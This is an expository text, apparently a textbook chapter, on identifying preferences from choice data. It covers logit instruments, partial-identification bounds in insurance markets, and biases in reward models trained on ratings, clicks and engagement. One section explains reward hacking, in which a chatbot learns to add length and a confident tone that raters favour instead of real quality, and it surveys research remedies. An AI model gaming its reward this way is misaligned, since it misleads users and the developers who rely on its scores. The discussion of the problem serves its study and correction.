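In a plain logit model with J equally attractive products, each sold by a different firm, and an equally attractive option of buying nothing, each firm's markup is proportional to (J + 1)/J. Removing one of 10 products raises the other markups by about 1%, while removing one of 100 raises them by about 0.01%. Ten times as many products therefore makes one rival's effect about a hundred times smaller, but ten times as many observations reduces the sampling error only by a factor of about three.

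Timothy Armstrong showed in 2016 that instruments built from rivals' characteristics can lose their power as the number of products in a market grows. Collecting data from more markets of the same size doesn't weaken them this way.

As a remedy, Amit Gandhi and Jean-François Houde proposed in 2019 to measure how close each product is to its rivals. In a market with 100 cars, the total size of all the rival cars is nearly the same for every model, but the number of rivals of a similar size can vary a lot. A car with many close substitutes should lose more customers when its price rises. These instruments are mainly useful for estimating how readily buyers switch between similar products. Changes in costs are better for estimating the effect of price itself, because a firm's costs affect its price however many rivals it has.

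An instrument that counts close rivals is still valid only if firms don't choose their products in response to hidden demand. The recentering method of Borusyak and colleagues addresses that problem for instruments that include cost shocks, but it doesn't work for an instrument made only of product characteristics, because the expected value it subtracts would be the instrument itself, which leaves zero.

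### How far back to go in a demonstration

When past states serve as instruments for recorded demonstrations, the analyst has to go back far enough to escape the hidden noise, and every step back weakens the instrument. Suppose each state has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, so its correlation with the state k steps earlier is 0.8ᵏ. Keane and Neal give the formula F = N · R²/(1 − R²), where N is the number of observations and R² is the square of that correlation. With 500 observations, F falls quickly:

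| Steps back | Correlation with the current state | F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 890 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 180 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 60 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6 |

To get F above 105, an analyst needs about 60 observations at one step back and about 9,000 at ten steps back. These figures hold only if the observations are independent. In a real recording, chance variation carries over from one step to the next, so the analyst should calculate F with standard errors that allow for this, and F will often be lower.

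The analyst can't use F to choose the lag, because F is always highest for the most recent state, which is also the most likely to share noise with the current action. In the drone example with longer gusts, the position one step back was a strong instrument but gave the wrong answer. Going back too far is also risky, because older states are weaker instruments, and a little leftover noise biases the estimate more when the instrument is weak.

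Weak instruments are harder to detect when the rule is a neural network, because F measures how well the past predicts the state itself, while the network may also depend on the state's square or on more complicated features. If the states are normally distributed, predicting the square from five steps back is as hard as predicting the state from ten. F is then about 6 for the quadratic part of the rule and 60 for the linear part, so the data could be enough to estimate the pilot's average response precisely but not how that response changes far from the line.

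The standard cutoffs for weak instruments don't apply to these methods either. Andrews and colleagues note that the main test for weak instruments when noise has unequal variance or is correlated across observations was derived for two linear estimators, and that a different estimator would need a different test. The test that Zeng and colleagues use to choose a past state doesn't measure the instrument's strength, and their main text reports no F statistic or other measure of it.

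Two of the ideas from economics could still help. The first is to repeat Bound and colleagues' experiment by replacing each past state with one from an unrelated recording and retraining the policy. If the policy barely changes, the real past states were contributing little. The second, borrowed from the Anderson-Rubin test, is to check whether the past state predicts the errors of the policy learned by simple cloning. If it doesn't, the data can't distinguish that policy from the corrected one, either because there was no hidden noise to remove or because the instrument is too weak to reveal it.

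## Bounds on preferences when the data fit many of them

When the data fit several explanations, an analyst using partial identification states only the assumptions they can defend and reports every answer consistent with those assumptions and the data. The alternative is to keep adding assumptions until only one answer is left.

### Bounding the 70%

Consider again the service where 70% of users pick A. Suppose that an unknown share c of users saw only A, that everyone else saw both items, and that nobody saw only B. The users who saw only A all picked it. Among the free choosers, who saw both items, the share picking A is therefore

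(0.7 − c) / (1 − c).

If the service is confident that c is at most 20%, this share lies between 62.5% and 70%, and the value gap lies between 0.51 and 0.85, so free choosers prefer A on average. At c = 40% the share falls to 50%, and at c = 50% it falls to 40%. If c could exceed 40%, we can't tell which item free choosers prefer.

When c is 20%, half of all users saw both items and picked A, and 30% saw both and picked B. Nobody knows what the other 20%, who saw only A, would have picked if they had seen both. If everyone saw both items, A's share could be anything from 50% to 70%. Applying A's 62.5% share among users who saw both to all users assumes that those who saw only A have the same tastes as the rest, which may not be true.

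Sampling error is a separate source of uncertainty. With 1,000 users, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% runs from about 67% to 73%, which widens the range for free choosers to between 59% and 73%. With a million users, that range is 62.4% to 70.1%. The remaining width comes from not knowing c, so more clicks of the same kind won't reduce it, but a log of what appeared on users' screens could. If the log showed that at most 5% of users saw only A, the range would shrink to between 68.4% and 70%.

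### Adding up types of people

In 2007, Charles Manski showed how to bound people's choices from a menu they have never been offered. The method treats the population as a mixture of types, where a type is a list of what someone would choose from every menu.

Suppose the service adds item C, which resembles B but is slightly better. In separate tests, 70% of users pick A over B, 60% pick A over C, and 80% pick C over B. The analyst wants to know what share would pick A from all three, and assumes that tastes are the same in every test.

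1. List the types. Someone with consistent preferences ranks the three items in one of six ways.
2. Turn each test into an equation. For example, the shares of the three rankings that place A above B must add up to 70%.
3. Among all the shares that satisfy these equations, find the smallest and largest total for the two rankings that place A first.

The last step is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when there are many types. Here the answer is between 40% and 60%. Without the test of C against B, it would be between 30% and 60%. A logit model fitted to the first two tests would predict exactly 48%, but it would also predict that 61% of users pick C over B, when 80% actually do.

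Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, extend this approach to people dividing a budget among goods. The paper groups the infinitely many ways to divide a budget into a finite number of patches. All purchases in a patch reveal the same thing about a person's preferences, so a linear program over types still works. The resulting bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions.

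Types can also help with confounders. In the earlier example, the half of users who saw A first picked it 90% of the time, and the half who saw B first picked A 50% of the time. Suppose an analyst who doesn't know about tiredness wants to predict A's share if everyone saw A first. The users who already saw A first would still pick it 90% of the time. The other half could pick A anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so the overall share is between 45% and 95%.

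*Partial Identification in Nonseparable Binary Response Models with Endogenous Regressors*, by Gu and Russell (2022), uses additional assumptions to rule out types. If the analyst assumes that seeing A first never puts anyone off it, this rules out people who would pick A only when it comes second, and raises the lower bound to 70%. That was the true answer in the example, because order had no effect. But the bounds also include the misleading 90%, so the designer still can't tell whether moving A would help.

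### When nobody knows which options people considered

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* bounds preferences using households' choices of car insurance deductibles. It assumes only that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles on offer, and makes no assumption about how people come to consider some options and overlook others. A household can then have overlooked at most two better options, so its choice must be among its three best.

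This implies that the share of households choosing a given deductible can't exceed the share for whom it is among the three best. Similar inequalities hold for groups of deductibles. The researchers try different distributions of risk aversion and keep those that satisfy all the inequalities, allowing for sampling error.

They applied this to 111,890 US households. To avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, a household with average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307 on top of the expected loss of $100. The researchers also fitted two models that specify exactly how households come to consider each deductible. One gave a range of $115 to $117 for this extra amount, and the other gave $211 to $216. Both ranges are narrow, but they are almost $100 apart because the models make different assumptions.

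A model with full attention also can't explain why about 15% of households chose a $200 deductible. Raising the deductible from $100 to $200 reduced the premium by the same amount as raising it from $200 to $250. Anyone willing to take on an extra $100 of risk for this saving should have been willing to take on another $50 for the same saving, and anyone who wasn't should have stayed at $100. In the model, $200 is almost never the best choice. The model therefore implies that these households overlooked a better one, though they may instead have chosen in some way that it leaves out. When the researchers added random shocks half as large as the typical price difference between neighboring deductibles, they could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk.

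### Demand for health insurance in California

The same data can give tight bounds for one question and useless bounds for another. Suppose 40% of people buy an insurance plan at $50 a month and 25% buy it at $100. If tastes are stable, between 25% and 40% would buy it at $75. Raising the price from $50 to $100 would cost people an average of $12.50 to $20 a month, including those who never buy. But if the insurer withdrew the plan, the data would put no upper limit on the average loss, because nobody has tested how much the keenest buyers would pay.

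Tebaldi, Torgovitsky and Yang (2019), in *Nonparametric Estimates of Demand in the California Health Insurance Exchange*, apply this reasoning to a market with four levels of coverage. They assume that each person picks the option whose value to them most exceeds its price, but they don't assume a particular distribution of values. They group together all values that lead to the same choices at every relevant price, which leaves between 195,000 and 900,000 groups, depending on the region and the question. They then compute the bounds with linear programs.

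Prices vary because government rules set premiums and subsidies by age and income. Tebaldi and colleagues assume that tastes don't vary within narrow bands, such as people aged 36 to 40 with incomes of 150% to 200% of the poverty line. Price differences within a band can then serve as an instrument.

The first three rows of the table show the effects of cutting subsidies by $10 a month, which raises what every subsidized buyer pays. Before the change, 28% of eligible adults had coverage. The last column gives the range of estimates from five logit and probit models.

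| Effect | Bounds | Logit and probit models |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share with coverage | 1.8 to 6.7 points | 2.5 to 3.5 points |
| Yearly loss to consumers | $62 to $74 million | $57 to $84 million |
| Yearly saving in subsidies | $207 to $602 million | $267 to $339 million |
| Yearly loss to consumers if Silver plans disappeared | At least $12 million | $149 to $292 million |

The models with a fixed formula may be right about coverage, but other distributions of values fit the choices equally well and imply that almost twice as many people would drop out. A policymaker could not learn this from the models' confidence intervals, which for the plain logit and probit models are too narrow to see on the researchers' chart.

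The bounds on the loss to consumers are much tighter, because someone who keeps their plan loses exactly $10 a month and someone who drops coverage loses at most $10. Four of the five models gave estimates outside these bounds, some too high and one too low. Estimates can fall outside the bounds because the researchers fitted the models by a different method.

Silver plans are the second-cheapest of the four levels of coverage, and the government makes them especially generous for people on low incomes. The data give no upper bound on the loss from removing them, and more data at similar prices wouldn't either. An upper bound would require observing a price so high that nobody buys a Silver plan. Weak instruments can also produce unbounded intervals, but a larger sample can often make those finite.

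Tebaldi and colleagues also weakened the assumption that tastes are stable within each band. When they let the density of values differ by up to 20% between neighboring age and income groups, the range for the fall in coverage widened to between 2.2 and 10.2 points. Without any such assumption, the fall could be anything from zero to all 28 points. These estimates hold insurers' decisions fixed, although insurers might well respond to a subsidy cut.

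### Changing the assumed shocks

An analyst can test how much the answer changes as the distribution of shocks moves away from the assumed one, instead of dropping the assumption altogether. Suppose 70% of users pick A when it is free and 60% pick it when it costs $1. The table shows predictions for higher prices from three models that fit both observed shares exactly.

| Distribution of the shocks' difference | A costs $5 | A costs $10 |
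|---|---|---|
| Normal (probit) | 20% | 1.4% |
| Logistic (logit) | 20% | 2.7% |
| Cauchy, with many extreme values | 21% | 9.4% |

The models predict nearly the same share for A at $5. At $10, the share depends on how many people like A extremely strongly, and the observed choices contain no information about that. Without an assumption about the distribution of preferences, A's share at $10 could be anything from zero to 60%.

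*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, by Christensen and Connault (2019), turns this comparison into a systematic search. The analyst starts with a standard distribution and sets a limit on the statistical distance between it and the true one. An algorithm then finds the smallest and largest predictions among all distributions within the limit that match the observed choices and satisfy the rest of the model. The analyst repeats this with larger limits, and under some technical conditions the range of predictions eventually reaches the bounds that require no assumption about the distribution's shape.

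Christensen and Connault's examples include a dynamic choice model like the one Rust used for bus engines. In this model, the distribution of the shocks affects how the analyst converts choice probabilities into rewards and predicts behavior under a new policy. It also affects the person's planning, because Zurcher's value for next month depends on the shocks he expects. Each candidate distribution must therefore reproduce the observed choices and satisfy the Bellman equation both before and after the policy change. They found important asymmetries in this example, which an analyst who considered only tiny changes to the distribution might have missed.

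The analyst has to judge how large a limit is reasonable. The method can show how far the shocks would have to depart from the standard distribution before a conclusion fails, but not whether a departure that large is plausible.

### Which rewards each kind of data can separate

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem for reward functions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) group together reward functions that would produce the same data of a given kind. Those data are sufficient for a particular use if all the functions in each group give the same result for that use.

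The table applies this test to three kinds of data.

| Data | Rewards the data can't separate | A use that is safe | A use that isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action in each state | All those with the same best actions | Acting well in the same environment | Choosing well after the best action disappears |
| How often a softmax chooser takes each action | Those that differ by reward shaping | Predicting choices after an action disappears | Predicting choices after actions lead somewhere new |
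| An error-free ranking of outcomes | All those with the same order | Picking the best of several certain outcomes | Choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble |

An example illustrates the last row. Suppose someone ranks three outcomes, which could be worth either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3 to them. The ranking is the same in both cases. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes is worth 1.5 on average, so the person should choose the coin toss over the middle outcome in the first case and the middle outcome in the second.

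Skalse and colleagues prove that processing the data can't remove this kind of ambiguity, because two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result from any calculation based on that data. An engineer can therefore check whether a kind of data is adequate before collecting any, if the model linking rewards to behavior is right.

### Mistakes or missing information

An expert who seems to make mistakes may have known something that nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, the results of standard inverse reinforcement learning may suggest that B is better and that doctors choose the wrong treatment 25% of the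 time, even though the records are equally consistent with doctors who always choose the right one.

Benac and colleagues assume that the experts acted almost optimally and estimate how much missing information this would require:

1. Fit a single reward function to all the recorded decisions in the usual way.
2. Freeze that function, then allow a separate adjustment to the rewards in each recording. Find the smallest adjustments that make the experts' actions look close to optimal.

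The average size of the adjustments measures how much relevant information may be missing. In simulated navigation tasks, it was 1.2 and 1.1 when the recordings left out one yes-or-no fact, and 2.7 when they left out two. In data on how clinicians treated low blood pressure in intensive care, it was 13.7 when the algorithm was given only the time of each decision. Adding measurements with little information about treatment barely changed it (13.6), but using all 14 recorded clinical variables reduced it to 5.6.

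These sizes have no natural unit and depend on how much randomness the analyst assumes in the experts' choices, so they are useful mainly for comparing versions of the same dataset. With all the variables included, the adjustments also raised the share of clinicians' actions that the model predicted correctly from 63% to 89%. A separate adjustment for each patient's stay could explain mistakes as well as good decisions, so this improvement isn't evidence that the clinicians were right. A hospital would have to find out what clinicians saw at the bedside to know whether they were right or mistaken.

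### Choosing when the answer is a range

A service has to pick a layout even if it doesn't know which item users prefer. Suppose all it knows is that at most half of its users saw only A, so between 40% and 70% of free choosers prefer A. The table gives invented satisfaction scores for three layouts at the two ends of that range. A layout's regret is how far its score falls below the best score in the same column.

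| Layout | 70% prefer A | 40% prefer A | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Show A first, then B | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Show both equally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A worst-case rule picks the layout with the highest worst score, which is the one that shows both options equally. This layout guarantees a score of at least 4 but gives up 6 points if most users prefer A. Minimax regret picks the layout that shows A first, because the most it could fall short of the best layout is smaller than for any other layout.

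A Bayesian rule assigns a probability to each possibility and picks the action with the highest average score. If the service assigns a 60% probability to the first column being right, hiding B scores 6.0 on average, showing A first scores 5.4, and showing both equally scores 4.0, so the service would hide B. If that probability were between 25% and 50%, it would show A first.

The Bayesian choice depends on a probability that the clicks can't correct. In *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023) note that more data never update beliefs about which value within the identified set is true. Two services with different initial beliefs could therefore choose different layouts even after seeing the same billion clicks.

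Minimax regret has a different weakness, because adding an option that the service rejects can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose the designer adds a fourth layout that hides A and scores 0 in the first column and 10 in the second. Its largest regret is 10, so the service wouldn't choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of showing A first to 7, so the service now chooses to show both equally, which has a largest regret of 6.

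Christensen and colleagues recommend a compromise. For each plausible estimate of the quantities the data identify, they calculate each action's largest regret over the identified set. They then average these largest regrets over the estimates to account for sampling error, and pick the action with the smallest average.

They illustrate this with a decision about whether to offer job training to young people in Germany, based on 14 experiments with other groups. They assume a limit on how much the training's effect can differ between a new group and an earlier one, which depends on how different the groups are. Each experiment then gives a range for the effect in the new group, and the overlap between the ranges gives the bounds.

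A simpler method, which treats the estimated bounds as exact, led to a different recommendation for some groups than the averaged rule did. If the estimated lower bound is exactly zero, for example, the program appears unable to do harm under the simpler method. The averaged rule accounts for the possibility that the true bound is slightly lower, in which case the program could do harm.

### Are bounds too wide to use?

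Canen and Song (2021), in *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, note that an identified set can be too large to help with policy and may even include contradictory predictions. They observe that researchers often respond by adding restrictions with little justification.

Canen and Song propose a more principled way to narrow the set. They mainly consider models that allow more than one outcome, such as a market where either of two firms could enter but not both. The analyst usually knows little about what determines which firm enters, so Canen and Song keep the parameter values whose predictions change least when the assumed rule for selecting an outcome changes slightly. In their market-entry example, these values make situations with more than one possible outcome as rare as possible.

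This is a reasonable way to find predictions that don't depend heavily on an arbitrary assumption. But a stable prediction is no more likely to be true than an unstable one that fits the data equally well. Canen and Song acknowledge that the size of the narrower set doesn't indicate how much the data reveal. Analysts using the method should therefore report the full set too.

Wide bounds are also less of a problem when the same action is best throughout the range. With the scores above, suppose the service knew that c was at most 20% and that each score changed linearly between the two columns. Hiding B would score at least 7.5 for any share between 62.5% and 70%, while showing A first would score at most 7, so the service could act without knowing the exact share. If c could be as high as 50%, the best layout would depend on the true share, and the service would have a good reason to start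 recording what its users see.

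## Ratings, clicks and engagement as evidence of what users want

Companies that run chatbots and recommendation feeds learn what users want mostly from ratings, clicks and time spent. Each of these reflects the situation as well as the user's preferences, as the choice of an insurance plan does. But a company can often run experiments on its own product, and how well it can separate preferences from the situation depends largely on which experiments it runs.

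Chatbots usually learn from ratings in two stages. People compare pairs of responses, and engineers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a score to any response to any prompt. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses y and z,

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y) − r(x,z)))).

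This is the logit formula for two options, with the score r as the value. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of the comparisons, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. This does no harm when the chatbot only has to choose among responses to the same prompt, but the company can't tell from the scores which topics the chatbot handles badly.

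### When users write the prompts they judge

People often judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. What they ask about is related to what they like, so their tastes can act as a confounder.

Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about drug doses with full figures or with a short reply that refers the user to a pharmacist. Nurses prefer the full figures 90% of the time, and other users prefer them 30% of the time. If nurses write 90% of the dosage questions, the full figures win 84% of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons scores them 1.66 higher than the short reply. The company then puts the chatbot in an app for the general public, where nurses write only 10% of the dosage questions. Only 36% of those asking now prefer the full figures, but the reward model still gives them a much higher score.

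Three conditions would justify reading the scores as predictions of what people would prefer if the chatbot gave them these responses. The first is consistency, meaning that the recorded preference is the one the person would have in actual use. A paid rater who skims both responses may record a different one. The second is no confounding. Among people and prompts that look the same in the records, whether a person judges a pair of responses must be unrelated to which response they would prefer. The third is overlap, meaning that every kind of person has some chance of judging every kind of prompt and response.

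Recording people's occupations would remove the confounding in the example. The company could estimate a gap of 2.20 for nurses and −0.85 for everyone else, then weight the groups to match the new app's users. But this requires overlap, meaning that both groups asked about doses. If only nurses had, the reward model would have to extrapolate other users' preferences from their judgments on other topics. Even if they like long, thorough answers about cooking, that is weak evidence about whether they want a table of doses.

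This matters when the users change or when a company wants to tailor responses to individuals. If the company will keep serving the same people with the same questions, the 84% is the right figure.

Randomization can help, but its benefits depend on what the company randomizes.

| What the company randomizes | What it can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges which prompt | How different groups judge the same responses | Whether they would judge the same way if they had needed the answer |
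| Which responses appear | Which response the prompt's writers prefer | Which feature they liked, and what other people would prefer |
| Which response comes first | Preferences without the effect of position | Everything else about who judged what |

Assigning prompts at random would solve the problem with nurses but somewhat reduce consistency, because a nurse who asks about a dose knows the patient, while a stranger judging the answer has to imagine one. Randomizing responses takes little extra work, since chatbots already generate them partly at random.

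### Feedback from people who choose to give it

Most users never leave a rating, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 1,000 people get the same response and 600 of them are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied users and 20% of the others leave a rating, the company receives 30 positive ratings and 80 negative ones, so only 27% of the ratings are positive.

The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that a similar user would leave one. Here that gives 30/0.05 = 600 satisfied users and 80/0.20 = 400 dissatisfied ones, which recovers the true 60%. But the company doesn't know those probabilities, because it can't see how many of the 890 silent users were satisfied. It can estimate how response rates vary with things it records, such as the topic or the time of day, but this doesn't correct for annoyed users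 responding more often unless the records also show who is annoyed. Surveying a random sample of users would correct for it if nearly all of them answered.

Mistaken ratings need a separate correction. If 10% of people press the wrong button, a true approval rate of 60% turns into 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and a company that knows the error rate can reverse the calculation. It could estimate the error rate by showing people the same response twice. If the mistakes were independent, 18% of people would contradict themselves, but people who had changed their minds would also give contradictory ratings.

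Companies can also use actions that people take for their own purposes, such as copying a response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that users copy a response only if they like it and are also inclined to act, so that

chance of a copy = chance of liking × chance of acting.

Users often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy casual conversation. Suppose they like 60% of factual answers and copy half of those, and like 80% of conversational replies and copy 5% of those. The copy rates are then 30% and 4%. A reward model trained with every uncopied response labeled a failure would score the factual answers higher, although users like a larger share of the conversational replies.

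The ImplicitRM method trains one network to estimate the chance that a user likes a response and another to estimate the chance that the user acts on it. It then counts each uncopied response as partly liked and partly disliked. In the example, 70% of factual answers are not copied, and 30% of all factual answers are liked but not copied, so each uncopied factual answer counts as 43% liked (30/70). The networks learn from these weights, and the method recalculates the weights as the networks improve.

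Wang and colleagues simulated copying in three datasets with known ratings and then tried to predict the ratings. In a safety dataset, treating uncopied responses as disliked explained 55% of the variation in ratings, while ImplicitRM explained 79%. In the other two datasets, ImplicitRM raised the share explained from 12% to 31% and from 15% to 52%.

The method is provably unbiased if its estimated weights are correct, but copies alone can't show whether they are. A copy rate of 30% could mean that users like 60% of answers and copy 50% of those, or that they like 50% and copy 60% of those. The two networks enter the formula in the same way, so swapping them would fit the copies equally well.

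Something else has to determine which network represents preferences. In the main experiments, both networks used features from a language model already trained as a reward model, which may have helped, though ImplicitRM also did well with ordinary language models. The simulation also made the chance of acting depend on the true rating, whereas in the researchers' example of facts and conversation, it depends on the type of request.

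A company could make the copy button more prominent for a random half of its users. If copies rose by 20%, it would know that the chance of acting had risen by 20%. As in the insurance example, it would need other evidence to estimate the chance itself, such as direct ratings from people who didn't copy.

### Learning from past results

A publisher that has never run an experiment may still have years of headlines and click rates. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) warns that a language model trained on such records can learn false relationships between a text and people's responses to it. In an example from Loghmani's *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), rental listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because the properties are cheap. A model trained on the bookings might then use the word to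 advertise a luxury riverside property.

Loghmani demonstrated the problem with data from a question-and-answer website, where answers posted on Mondays tend to get higher scores. Questions show the same pattern and get more views early in the week, so the likely cause is traffic, not better writing. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday and trained a small language model on the modified answers. After learning to imitate them, the model used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its own answers, close to the expected one in seven. After further training to prefer higher-scoring answers, the share rose to 21.2%.

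In pairs where just one answer came from a Monday, that answer scored higher only slightly more often than it scored lower (958 cases against 887). A difference that small could easily be chance, yet the preference training raised the use of "Happy" by half.

Past results can still help predict which headlines users will click. The website Upworthy tested alternative headlines on randomly chosen visitors, and Loghmani used the tests to train two kinds of model. The first was trained on which headline won each test, and the second on a single headline from each test with its click rate, as if there had been no experiment. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.82 at picking winners in new tests and the second scored 0.74. The second was also trained on only about a quarter as many headlines, so confounding may not explain the whole gap.

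Loghmani's remedy, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a known confounder adds to each result, subtracts that amount, and trains the reward model on what is left. Loghmani tested it on sports headlines with invented performance scores:

score = positivity of the headline + 0.1 × popularity of the topic + noise.

In the harder version, each extra unit of positivity came with 10.5 fewer units of popularity. A cheerful headline therefore gained 1 directly and lost 1.05 through popularity, so it seemed to do slightly worse than a gloomy one. The table shows how positive the headlines were after training.

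| Training signal | Average positivity |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.45 |
| Raw scores | 0.49 |
| Raw scores, with popularity given to the reward model | 0.49 or 0.52 |
| Scores corrected by DeconfoundLM | 0.85 |
| True positivity plus noise | 0.88 |

The third row gives results for two ways of supplying the popularity figure. A reward model given this figure could in principle learn the right formula, because the score is a simple sum. So the failure in that row comes from training, not from a lack of identification.

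Loghmani estimated the effect of popularity with an instrument but doesn't say which variable it used. The teams' regions would qualify, since in this simulation they affect the score only through popularity. A real publisher would have to find its own instrument and argue that it is valid. The method also assumes that the important confounders are recorded, that their effects simply add to the effect of the text, and that the remaining noise is unrelated to everything recorded.

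Deciding what counts as a confounder is harder, because the same records can fit two explanations. If sad events attract readers and also produce sad headlines, subtracting popularity is correct. But if the sad headlines themselves attract readers, subtracting popularity removes an effect the publisher wants to measure. Loghmani raises a similar doubt about Upworthy, where click rates may have changed from month to month partly because the editors changed.

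### Instruments against reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a chatbot finds responses that score highly without being what people want. For example, if raters have tended to choose longer and more confident responses, the chatbot may learn to add length and confidence. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) proposes using an instrument to measure the effect of real quality on people's preferences. The instrument would be a randomly assigned template that controls a response's format independently of its content. The estimate would be the usual ratio, cov(Z,Y)/cov(Z,D), where Z is the template, D the response and Y the preference.

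Random assignment makes the template exogenous, but exclusion is a serious problem. Fokoué requires the instrument to affect preferences only through quality, and a template also changes surface features. A template that changed only the format couldn't be used to estimate the effect of quality. The estimator's denominator also requires a numerical measure of quality, and a company that had one wouldn't need a reward model.

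A template could still help with a narrower question, such as how length and detail each affect ratings. Suppose a 150-word limit lowers the average rating by 0.3 points. Raters may like long responses, or the limit may have made the chatbot leave out a useful step. One instrument can't separate the two effects. A company could add a second by giving the chatbot a reference book for a random half of its prompts, then measure the length and detail of every response. Two instruments can identify both effects if they shift length and detail in different proportions. But exclusion also requires that neither instrument changes anything else raters care about, such as tone, clarity or accuracy, and that seems very hard to defend for a whole page of text.

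A simpler method is to change one feature directly, by rewriting a response in fewer words and asking people to compare the two versions. This still assumes that the rewrite kept the content, but a reader can check that by reading both.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to find the features that should count, and proves that this is possible in two situations. In the first, the analyst has a measure of the unwanted feature, such as length, and keeps only the underlying features that are statistically independent of it. If thorough responses also tend to be long, this may discard thoroughness along with length.

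In the second situation, nobody has named the unwanted feature, but several people have rated the responses. The method keeps the features that influence every rater. Ng and colleagues assume that every feature that should count influences all the raters, and that no unwanted feature influences all of them. They acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters would be indistinguishable from a real preference. If all the raters trusted a confident tone, the reward model would therefore learn to reward confidence. Adding raters helps only if some of them lack the bias.

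Asking people for their reasons is another way to find out which feature mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* presents a method, ReCouPLe, that uses each explanation to direct the reward model toward relevant features and away from ones that merely accompanied the preferred behavior. The method's usefulness depends on whether people know why they chose, and someone swayed by a confident tone will probably say the answer was accurate.

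### Temptation and engagement

Even a perfect record of what people choose to watch or read may not show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a media platform to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

They model a user as two decision makers. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 looks ahead. The user sees a stream of items:

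1. While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v on average. After each item, there is a probability q that the interest continues. Otherwise it ends, and further items in that session are worth nothing.
2. Each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.
3. After each item, there is a probability p that system 1 takes over and moves straight to the next one. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay.
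4. System 2 also decides whether to visit at all, knowing what system 1 is likely to do.

The user sees an average of 1/(1 − q) items while interested and then p/(1 − p) more because of system 1. The value of a visit, compared with spending the time elsewhere, is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p).

The table sets v at 3 and W at 1.

| Chance that interest continues (q) | Chance that system 1 takes over (p) | Average items per visit | Net value of a visit |
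|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 80% | 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 80% | 92% | No visits | −1.5 if the user did visit |
| 90% | 80% | 14 | 16 |

A platform that makes its content steadily more tempting moves down the first four rows of the table. Visits nearly triple in length, then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users. The platform in their model tries to make users happy but assumes that longer visits mean happier users, which would be true if system 1 played no part.

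The third and fifth rows have the same average visit length, although a visit in one is worth 16 times as much as a visit in the other. A complete record of visit lengths wouldn't distinguish them either, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of lengths unchanged. A test that compared two such versions of the platform by time spent would find no difference.

The decision to visit is more informative because system 2 makes it. Someone whose visit is worth only 1 will skip it whenever something slightly better comes up, while someone whose visit is worth 16 will rarely miss a day. This assumes that system 1 doesn't open the app, which is doubtful for anyone with notifications turned on.

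Enforced breaks could also reveal p. In both the third and fifth rows, 2% of users leave after the first item. If a random group saw a pause at that point, system 2 would have time to decide, and everyone whose interest had ended would leave. That is 20% of users in the third row and 10% in the fifth. Dividing 2% by these figures gives the chance that system 1 doesn't take over, which is 10% in the third row and 20% in the fifth. A real pause might also annoy interested users into leaving, which would make the estimate overstate temptation.

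### Putting a price on self-control

Another approach is to see what people do when they can plan ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. In 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published an experiment on social-media use that randomized payments for cutting back and access to limits that people could set for themselves.

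An invented example shows how the two work together. Suppose someone spends 150 minutes a day on social media. Offering them $2.50 for every hour they give up reduces this to 100 minutes. Letting them set a binding limit in advance instead reduces it to 125. If every extra dollar has the same effect, the limit does as much as a payment of $1.25 an hour, which measures the temptation in dollars. The limit's effect also implies that temptation accounts for 25 of the 150 minutes, or one-sixth.

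The amount the person would pay for the $2.50 offer provides a check. They would earn $2.08 a day by giving up 50 minutes. Someone with no self-control problem would lose about $1.04 of enjoyment, so the offer would be worth the remaining $1.04 to them. For the tempted person, the relief of giving up the first 25 minutes makes up for the loss of the next 25, so the offer is worth the full $2.08. A person who values the offer above $1.04 therefore expects to use social media more than they want to.

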